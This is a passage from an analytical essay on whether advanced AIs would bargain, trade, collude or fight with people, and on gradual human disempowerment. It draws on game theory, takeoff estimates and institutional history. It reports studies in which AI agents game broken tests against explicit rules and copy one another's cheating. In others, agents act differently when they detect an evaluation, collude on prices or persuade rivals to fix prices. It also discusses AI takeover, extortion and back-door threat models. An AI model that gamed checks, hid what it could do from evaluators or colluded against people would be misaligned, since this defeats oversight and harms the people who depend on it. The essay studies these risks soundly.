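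Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that letting AIs own property would only change which rules they try to get around, from the ban on ownership to the rules on tax, pollution and weapons. Barnett answered that different values don't cause conflict by themselves, since people with very different preferences mostly live in peace. He cited Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard work in international relations.

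The political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly. Both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. So an explanation of a war must show why two states that wanted the same province, for example, couldn't find a bargain that both preferred to fighting.

An invented example shows why such bargains usually exist. Suppose people and an AI are competing for resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and people can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war. This is true whatever the AI would use the resources for. Barnett admits one kind of exception, an AI that values theft for its own sake, but he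 thinks few AIs would be like that.

Barnett is right that different values are not enough to cause a war, but Fearon found two main reasons why wars happen anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Suppose the AI has secretly found a flaw in people's defences and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while people put it at 0.5. The AI will insist on at least 0.7, but people will offer at most 0.6. The AI could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but then people would fix it. If it only claimed to have found one, people would have little reason to believe it, because a weak AI could make the same claim.

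Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) argues that such failures are especially likely with AIs, because their abilities are hard to measure and their reasoning is hard for people to read. He also thinks the two sides would lack focal points for limiting a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities, but an AI may have none. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), however, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

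### When the AI is getting stronger

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it. This matters most when one side is quickly gaining strength.

Suppose that people and the AI have resources worth 1 to divide in every period, and that each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today, but it will rise to 0.95 next period and stay there. The winner of a war gets everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 in every period because of the damage.

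If people attack now, they can expect 0.3 per period. Over all periods, that is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0.

If people keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this period, which is everything. From next period the AI could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it won't leave people more than 0.15. That is worth 0.9 × 0.15 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.35 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.35 to people, so they attack even though they will probably lose. The actual value of peace is lower, because by next period people would have so little chance of winning that they would expect to lose more than they gained by fighting, and the AI could keep everything without provoking a war.

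Both sides would gain if the AI could make a binding promise. Suppose it gave people everything now and guaranteed them 0.23 in every later period. Peace would then be worth about 3.07 to people, more than they would get from attacking. The AI would get 6.93, compared with 5.0 if people attacked, so it would agree to this today. But next period it would keep only 0.77 under the agreement and could get 0.85 by fighting, and no court could enforce its promise. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, not from the growth in power itself.

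Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger of a preventive war but think trade can overcome it. In this example, surprisingly little trade would be enough. If trade added 7% to the resources in every period of peace, and war ended the trade, peace could be worth up to 3.05 to people. However, the trade would have to continue after the AI became stronger, and the AI would have to leave people as much as it could without itself preferring war.

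Slower progress would help too. Suppose the AI's chance rose to 0.78 next period and reached 0.95 only the period after. People could then have everything for two periods and 0.15 afterwards, which is worth about 3.1. On the same generous assumption as before, they would no longer need to attack. This supports Goldstein's proposals to measure AI capabilities better and to cap how fast they increase. It is also a reason to fear a fast takeoff even if everyone is rational.

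An AI might be able to make its promises believable in ways that people can't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions training an AI to keep particular commitments and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check those commitments. This could make bargaining between AIs much safer. People would need to trust the tools, though, and if they could verify that an AI would keep a promise forever, they could probably verify much about its other goals too.

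### A bargain can still be terrible

People could avoid war with AIs and still get an unacceptable deal. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Byrnes points out that the "negotiated solution" may be extortion. As AIs stand to lose less from war and people have less to offer, the best deal people can get becomes worse. It might eventually be a painless death in return for not resisting, which is still better than a painful one.

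Byrnes also describes an AI that would profit from secretly starting a pandemic, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. It can't demand money in exchange for holding back, because the threat would expose the plan. And if people did pay, it could threaten them again five minutes later. He adds that human institutions work largely because most people care about following norms for their own sake, and that honest police and judges would be much harder to find if nearly everyone were a sociopath. Barnett replies that norms spread because they help people cooperate, so AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar norms.

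Barnett also thinks that AIs will have less reason to harm people as people become less important. He compares people to hunter-gatherers, whom a modern army could easily defeat but who rarely get in anyone's way. The comparison works against his optimism, because farmers and ranchers took most hunter-gatherers' land just to have the land, not over any quarrel with the people living there. Barnett does address this kind of harm when he discusses how people clear forests and kill the animals in them. He answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and might use technology to improve their own abilities. He also expects the economy to grow so much that people could retire comfortably even if AIs extorted some of their wealth, but this assumes that the AIs would take only some of it.

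### What people could still sell

The best economic reason to expect people and AIs to keep trading is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less than others do to make it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

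The same reasoning can apply to an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose the furniture maker is still working and can produce either one design or one chair in an hour, while an AI can produce either 100 designs or 10 chairs. The AI gives up 10 designs for every chair it makes, while she gives up only one. If the AI trades her five designs for a chair, she gets five designs for her hour's work instead of one. The AI saves a tenth of an hour, in which it can make 10 designs, and has five left after the trade. If it then became ten times better at designing but no better at making chairs, it could give her up to 100 designs per chair without being worse off. Greater ability can therefore make an AI more willing to hire people.

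But an AI's time isn't scarce in the way Alice's is, because it can copy itself. The copies need chips and electricity, so the AI will care about how much of them each task uses. Suppose the food, land and energy that support the furniture maker for each hour she works could run the AI for 15 minutes. The AI could make 25 designs in that time, but her chair is worth at most 10 designs to it. She and the AI would still gain from trading as long as she was alive and working. But the AI would bid more for the resources she lives on than it would willingly pay her in wages.

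Comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that everyone can earn enough to live on. Suppose a woman makes chairs and sells them to an AI. If she owned no land, the AI could outbid her for food. Owning land would let her live on the rent for as long as the law protected her, but an AI strong enough to ignore the law would gain more by taking the land than it would lose by no longer getting her chairs.

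Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if energy is what limits an AI, it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that chips will be the limit, because people don't need advanced chips to survive. An AI that was short of chips might pay people well to look after its computers, and a very capable one might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. That is plausible for a while. But the AI would also have strong reason to build more chip factories, and as the supply of chips grew, energy and land would become more valuable to it again.

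People might also stay better than AIs at some jobs for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein give delicate manual work as an example, and they think AIs trained on human writing might prefer people for certain tasks. They also observe that farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy as they became more efficient, so work that is hard to automate could come to earn a larger share. AIs would have reason to tell people which skills they wanted to buy. But people take years to retrain, and a new skill might lose its value before they finish learning it.

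### Talking ants

Pessimists often dismiss the idea that AIs would trade with people by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects or looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for about $5 worth of sugar. For that price it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

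Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AIs will be able to talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't stop AIs from trading with people. She also rejects the idea that the strong can always take what they want from the weak. We could kill ants and take their crumbs, but we couldn't get them to do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, that way.

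Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large gap in intelligence rules out trade, but it is less reassuring about how long the trade would last. She concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can. An AI could also build a replacement for us. If ants could talk, a cleaning company might hire them this year and still switch to tiny robots once those became cheaper.

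Being able to communicate also makes it easier to give orders. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and used that ability to make them work without wages. One of Grace's own examples of a useful deal is telling ants to leave the house so we don't have to kill them. Both sides do better than if we poisoned the ants, but the ants still lose their home.

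## Whether power stays spread among many AIs

An AI has reason to trade with people or respect their property only while somebody could make it worse off for doing otherwise. Most of the optimists described so far therefore expect AI to gain power gradually, giving people time to find and fix faults. They also expect that no AI or group of AIs will grow stronger than everyone else combined. Either expectation could be wrong without the other being wrong. AIs might develop over decades and then join forces, or become powerful within a year and remain rivals.

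### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual progress would help very little. They divide AI development into the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can test their alignment methods only in the first period, while AI is too weak to resist correction, but the methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. They conclude that alignment has to succeed on the first try once AI is that capable, however much testing came before.

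Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect a sharp line between powerless AIs and those that could easily take over the world. They argue that agents' power varies along a range, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can watch what goes wrong and correct it. They add that chatbots became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them, without finding a general solution to alignment.

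Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about slow growth with a fable about dragons. Slow growth is little help to someone who enslaves young dragons, because the adults will eventually act together and burn him to death. Barnett and colleagues reply that people have years of experience making AIs safer but know nothing about how dragons mature.

Barnett and colleagues are right that there will be many increasingly realistic rehearsals. But even if AIs gain power gradually, there will be a first point at which they could win, and what people learned from earlier AIs has to hold there too. And unlike a steamboat boiler, an AI may behave differently when someone is testing it. For *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart,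 often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve.

Iteration should therefore keep fixing faults that users run into, such as flattery or broken code, but it is much less reliable for faults that an AI has reason to hide. The dragons in the fable also win because they act together, and slow growth does not prevent that.

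The speed of AI progress still matters because it determines how many versions people can study while mistakes are survivable. A company that finished a new model every two months would produce 60 if AI took ten years to cross the middle range, but only three if it took six months.

### When software improves itself

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AIs might take over AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AIs could do all of this research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would get more work out of the same chips, which would speed up the research. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement would take more effort than the one before.

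They capture the balance in a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. They illustrate it with a toy model that starts with one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings take:

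| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

If the papers needed triple each time, *r* is about 0.63 and progress fades. If they grow by half, *r* is about 1.7 and progress accelerates so much that, on paper, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs do the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

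2^(1/*r*) / 2

This is exactly 1 when *r* is 1. Above that, every doubling is quicker than the last, and below it every doubling is slower.

An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the first five still fit into 300 days and make the software 32 times better. If *r* were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and an infinite series of them would finish in less than three months. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

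Estimates of *r* are poor. Eth and Davidson cite calculations by the research group Epoch AI that put it at 1.4 for image recognition (plausibly 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. They conclude that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software. They accept that a shortage of chips for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress, but they think AIs could find ways to make experiments and training more efficient.

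Assadi, whose case for AI property rights fails if one AI gets far ahead of everyone else, trusts the chess estimate most because it comes from a record of actual changes to a chess program. Other estimates rely on rough stand-ins for research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees. He thinks *r* is about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but he puts the chance of a software explosion at 5–10% because past progress also relied on ever more chips and data. During an explosion there would be no time to build many chips, and the AIs would have to make their own data, which works for chess but not for subjects like geography that require information from the outside world.

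### The measurements of 2026

Assadi last edited his essay in January 2026. Much of the evidence since then uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimated from newer data that it was doubling about every three and a half months, and expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. By then the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. These figures are rough, partly because few people have done the longest tasks. In January METR had timed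 people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

AI does much worse on the work researchers actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50% success rate that METR uses as its standard, but on tasks about a ninth as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in a real workplace, and that the gap is growing.

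Naam is right about the level, but the trend in OpenAI's data is still steep. In March its agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they were completing 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started handing over easier work.

A software explosion would also need AIs to do all the research, and they are good at only some of it. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's staff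 credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One researcher said he was still better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next year,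 but had little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Another limitation is that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest.

OpenAI has published another measure, the pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models, and says that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws suggest it should have slowed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, as Mowshowitz reports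 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Even if the curve is accurate, it is weak evidence about *r*, because OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI progress is to accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. It measures ability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and calculates that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. It estimates that each point has recently made research roughly 9% more productive, so progress would not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the figure has been rising.

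They also explain why an acceleration might stall. Suppose building a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would fall only by half. Or AIs might become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else, and then the explosion would do little to help them take over the world. But people can't count on a warning, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that AI research could start to feed on itself before anyone could see it speeding up. The paper also shows that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, so the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

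Assadi's estimate of 5–10% now looks too low. When he made it, nobody had yet seen the process he was estimating. METR has since found a good part of it happening inside a leading company, although people still supply most of the ideas. His argument about fixed chips still stands, since no company has tried to make progress without buying more chips.

The case for gradual growth can also fail without an explosion, because fast progress turns a small lead into a large one. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software doubled in efficiency about every six months before any automation. At that pace, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival has software about 1.4 times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would make its software eight times as efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in restricting the best models because free ones are only a few months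 behind, but with monthly doubling, a gap of a few months might leave no one able to resist the leader.

### Stronger than anyone, weaker than everyone

Optimists expect that if several AIs stay roughly equal in power, they will police one another. An AI that tried to seize power would threaten the other AIs' plans as well as people's, so the others would have reason to report it, cut off its supplies or fight it, even if they didn't care about people.

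This protects people more than it might seem, because the strongest AI can still be much weaker than all the others combined. Suppose one AI has a strength of 20 and nine others have 10 each. The strongest is twice as powerful as any rival, but the others would have 90 if they united against it. To overpower them, it would have to become more than four and a half times as strong while their strength stayed the same.

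But the strongest AI could recruit partners. With four of them it would have 60, and the remaining five would have 50. It could give its partners a share of whatever the losers owned, and each of the others would have to decide whether to resist or to join early on good terms. European states took more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France, partly because France kept buying off its enemies or beating them one at a time. Prussia, for example, made a separate peace in 1795 and stayed out of the fighting for a decade.

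Mutual checks can also work without protecting weaker parties. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and none would let another grow much stronger. They kept the balance partly by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. Rival AIs might similarly prevent any one of them from taking over the world while agreeing to divide what people own among themselves.

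People might find allies in the mixed coalitions that Assadi expects, at least while they still have money, skills or armies to contribute.

### Could AIs act as one?

Rivalry protects people least if AIs are much better than people at making agreements with one another. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that they might be, because they could merge their goals. For example, one AI's goal might be to make paperclips and another's to make staples. If they are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the world's resources, each can expect to get 40% by fighting. Instead, they could build a successor together that gives both goals equal weight, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down. Each would then get the equivalent of 50%.

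A merger like this would avoid the commitment problem that makes bargains between growing and declining powers fragile. Neither side would have to trust the other to keep its promises, because a single successor would replace both. Groups of AIs that merged could also grow without the infighting that hampers large companies and empires. People couldn't easily take part, because someone would have to write down human goals in a form the successor could pursue, and nobody knows how to do that.

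Present AIs couldn't do it either. They are neural networks, large collections of numbers adjusted in training, and if they have goals, those goals aren't written anywhere in a form that another AI could copy. Each party would also gain by overstating its strength or how much it cared about a disputed resource. Even two agents with exactly the same goal can get in each other's way if they see different things or don't know what the other is about to do.

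AIs that couldn't merge might jointly design another AI to make all of them keep an agreement. Assadi calls this a treaty bot. He points out that one party might secretly plant a back door in the bot during construction, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it.

Interpretability tools might let AIs check one another's promises, which would make both mergers and treaty bots easier. People need the same tools to find out which AIs to trust, but better tools would weaken the case for relying on rivalry between AIs.

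AIs also don't need perfect coordination to be dangerous, since human conspirators manage with much less. Copies of one model begin with the same training, so they may have little to negotiate about. If four companies made all of the world's million AI agents, there could be closer to four checks on power than a million.

### Cheating that spreads

Another way checks could fail comes from the psychology of crowds: AIs may copy one another's misconduct without any agreement between them. The most thorough experiments on this are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six leading commercial models and fixed the plan and predictions for each in advance. Vaid counts 20,111 agents, treating each working session as one agent and counting it again in each round.

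The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests.

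In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Adding agents protects people much less when the agents imitate one another. Suppose a company relies on three agents to do a job honestly and considers itself safe as long as at least one of them does. If each cheated 7% of the time independently, all three would cheat on about one job in 3,000. If the first cheated 7% of the time and the other two each copied its cheating 94% of the time, all three would cheat on about one job in 16.

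Many agents copied a cheat even after it was caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission, but that they also learn from the record how to get past the faulty test, which would explain why they copied even rejected work.

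Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

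Some of the results support the idea that AIs can police each other. In a team with one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But the warnings had to come early, because once the cheat was in the record as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

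Vaid used a single OpenAI model for 14 of the 17 experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The agents weren't plotting against anyone, and they gained nothing beyond a passing mark. The study is therefore weak evidence that AIs would join a rebellion, but much better evidence that the number of AIs watching a task is a poor guide to the number of independent checks on it. The results for Claude suggest that a mix of models from different developers would be safer than many copies of one.

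### Collusion without an agreement

Markets depend on rivals not cooperating, so they are a good place to look for AIs that start to cooperate. Suppose the furniture maker buys timber from two suppliers, and each uses an AI to set its prices. At a high price, each supplier earns 10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that week, but then the other cuts its price too and both earn 5 a week. After three weeks, the supplier that cut its price first has earned 26 in total, when it would have earned 30 by keeping the price high. Two agents that care about long-run profit can therefore both keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. The furniture maker pays more, even if the AIs have no merged goals, treaty bots or ill will towards it.

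Language models have tacitly colluded in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. The instructions told the agents to pursue profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could not talk to each other. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, and the agents that charged more also wrote more in their plans about avoiding a price war.

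GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones have gone further when they could send messages. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.6 is an earlier model than the one that refused to cheat in Vaid's study. Another important difference is that Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade the cheat, while Andon Labs' instructions came close to encouraging price fixing.

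The experiments show that rival AIs can cooperate at a third party's expense through very simple arrangements as soon as it is profitable, although raising the price of a canned drink is far less serious than taking over the world. Human cartels have the same incentive, and they often collapse because a member secretly cuts its price or confesses to the authorities in return for a lighter penalty. Competition authorities can also look for AIs that collude. The effect of the wording suggests that owners could often prevent collusion if they wanted to, but they profit from the higher prices.

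New competitors are the usual remedy. A third timber supplier could undercut the other two and win the furniture maker's business, unless its own pricing agent, responding to the same market, also kept prices high.

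## Institutions that no longer depend on people

Competition between timber suppliers helps the furniture maker only because the suppliers want her money. Similarly, companies pay people because somebody has to do the work, and governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these reasons will weaken as AI takes over people's work, and that institutions will then treat people worse. Institutional sceptics point to how well markets and democracies have coped with powerful companies and dangerous machines, but that record comes entirely from societies that couldn't run without people.

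Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step because AI has replaced their participation. Unlike a takeover, it doesn't require a hostile AI, or anyone to seize power or break a law. For example, a company replaces its accountants because AI is cheaper, its competitors do the same to keep up, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each AI might do exactly what its owner wanted, in which case an auditor looking for rogue AIs would find nothing wrong.

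According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions partly through explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because institutions need them to function. The August 1991 coup in Moscow was an example of the second kind of influence. Its leaders wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused. They could block the attack because the plotters had nobody else to send, and the coup soon collapsed.

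### The economy

Companies need workers, which gives workers some bargaining power, and they need customers, most of whom live on wages. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main claim on what the economy produces. They would also lose their part in economic decisions, such as what to invest in.

A company can profit from sacking workers who are also its customers, despite the common argument that companies can't let their customers go broke. A furniture company that sacks its carpenters saves all of their wages and loses only the sale of the few chairs they would have bought. Companies can also sell to one another. If AI companies wanted enough timber for new buildings, timber suppliers could do very well without selling any to furniture makers. Companies would still have an incentive to please whoever had money, but that might be a few rich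 owners, or companies run largely by AIs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose two funds of equal size each earn 20% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second pays its human owners enough to live on and so grows by only 15%. After 30 years the second fund is 66 times its original size, but its share of the combined wealth has fallen from half to 22%, and after 60 years it is 7%. People who lived on savings under secure law, as Hanson suggests, could similarly be rich while others increasingly outbid them for land or pay for changes to the law.

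### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and they fear strikes and riots. Some historical evidence suggests that people gained political rights because governments needed them. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, having relied on them as soldiers and munitions workers during the First World War. But usefulness is only part of the explanation, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

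AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers at about the same time. Elections might continue, but a government that didn't need its citizens' cooperation could more easily manipulate or ignore the results. Replacing the security forces is the most worrying change, because a government with obedient AI police wouldn't have to fear a refusal like the one in Moscow, and it could watch everyone without the huge network of informers that East Germany needed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep the work of controlling AI, governments will still need some people, but perhaps not many.

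### Culture

Until recently, ideas could spread only if people thought of them and passed them on, so ideas that nobody found useful or interesting tended to die out. AI now writes articles and songs and keeps lonely people company. As AI does more of this, the spread of ideas may depend more on what captures attention, and eventually on what AIs pass to one another.

Culture is the weakest of the three cases. People can stop listening to a song even if they have no economic value, and they spread many ruinous ideas before AI existed. Culture matters to the argument mostly because it affects politics. People who get their news, advice and friendship from AI may come to think it natural for AI to run the government too.

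The three losses can reinforce one another. As AI companies earn more, they can spend more on lobbying and on influencing what people read. If this wins them lower taxes or looser rules, they earn still more. When one institution fails people, they usually turn to another. For example, underpaid workers ask the government for help, and citizens with a bad government turn to the press. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only shifts the burden to other institutions, and that it fails if those have also stopped needing people.

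### A government that lives on AI companies

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%. Over several decades AI makes the country five times as rich, while total wages halve:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 200 | 100 |
| Profits | 100 | 1,400 |
| Tax from wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax from profits | 30 | 420 |
| Total tax | 90 | 450 |

A training scheme that costs 5 and raises wages by 10% brings in 6 of extra tax at first, which covers its cost, but only 3 later. Better power lines that cost 5 and raise profits by 2% bring in only 0.6 at first, but 8.4 later. The later government can afford the training scheme much more easily, but it has a financial reason to build the power lines instead.

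The change also affects whom the government fears. A general strike would at first cost it at least two thirds of its revenue, but later only about 7%, provided the AI companies kept running. If four companies of equal size earned all the profits, each would pay 105 in tax. The government would then lose more than three times as much revenue if one of them moved abroad as it would if every worker stopped working.

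The figures are invented, and they leave out elections. Voters could insist on the training scheme even though it lost money, but the government would have less reason of its own to agree with them.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Ross (2014), in *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies of countries with valuable natural resources. He finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps cause violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

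Haber and Menaldo dispute the political part of this argument. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), they followed countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. In the published version (2011), they argue that earlier studies mostly compared different countries, and that other lasting differences between those countries may have affected both their politics and their reliance on oil. Part of the disagreement may come from the periods studied, because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s. Data from before then therefore include many governments that had oil but received little of the money.

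There is fairly good evidence that oil money helps existing dictators stay in power, but that evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that AI money would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, though it still taxes wages heavily and needs its workers.

Qatar only partly fits the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. Migrants do most of the work there and have few rights, while citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive generous benefits. So a government may look after people it doesn't need, and needing people doesn't guarantee that it will treat them well. But Qatari citizens have little say in how their country is run, as the argument predicts.

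AI also differs from oil in ways that could make its effects worse. Even the richest oil state needs loyal police and soldiers, because oil can't do their jobs, but AI might. An AI company can also threaten to move abroad, unlike an oil field.

### Workers' share of American income

If gradual disempowerment had begun, workers would probably be receiving a smaller share of income, as they are in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2%, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

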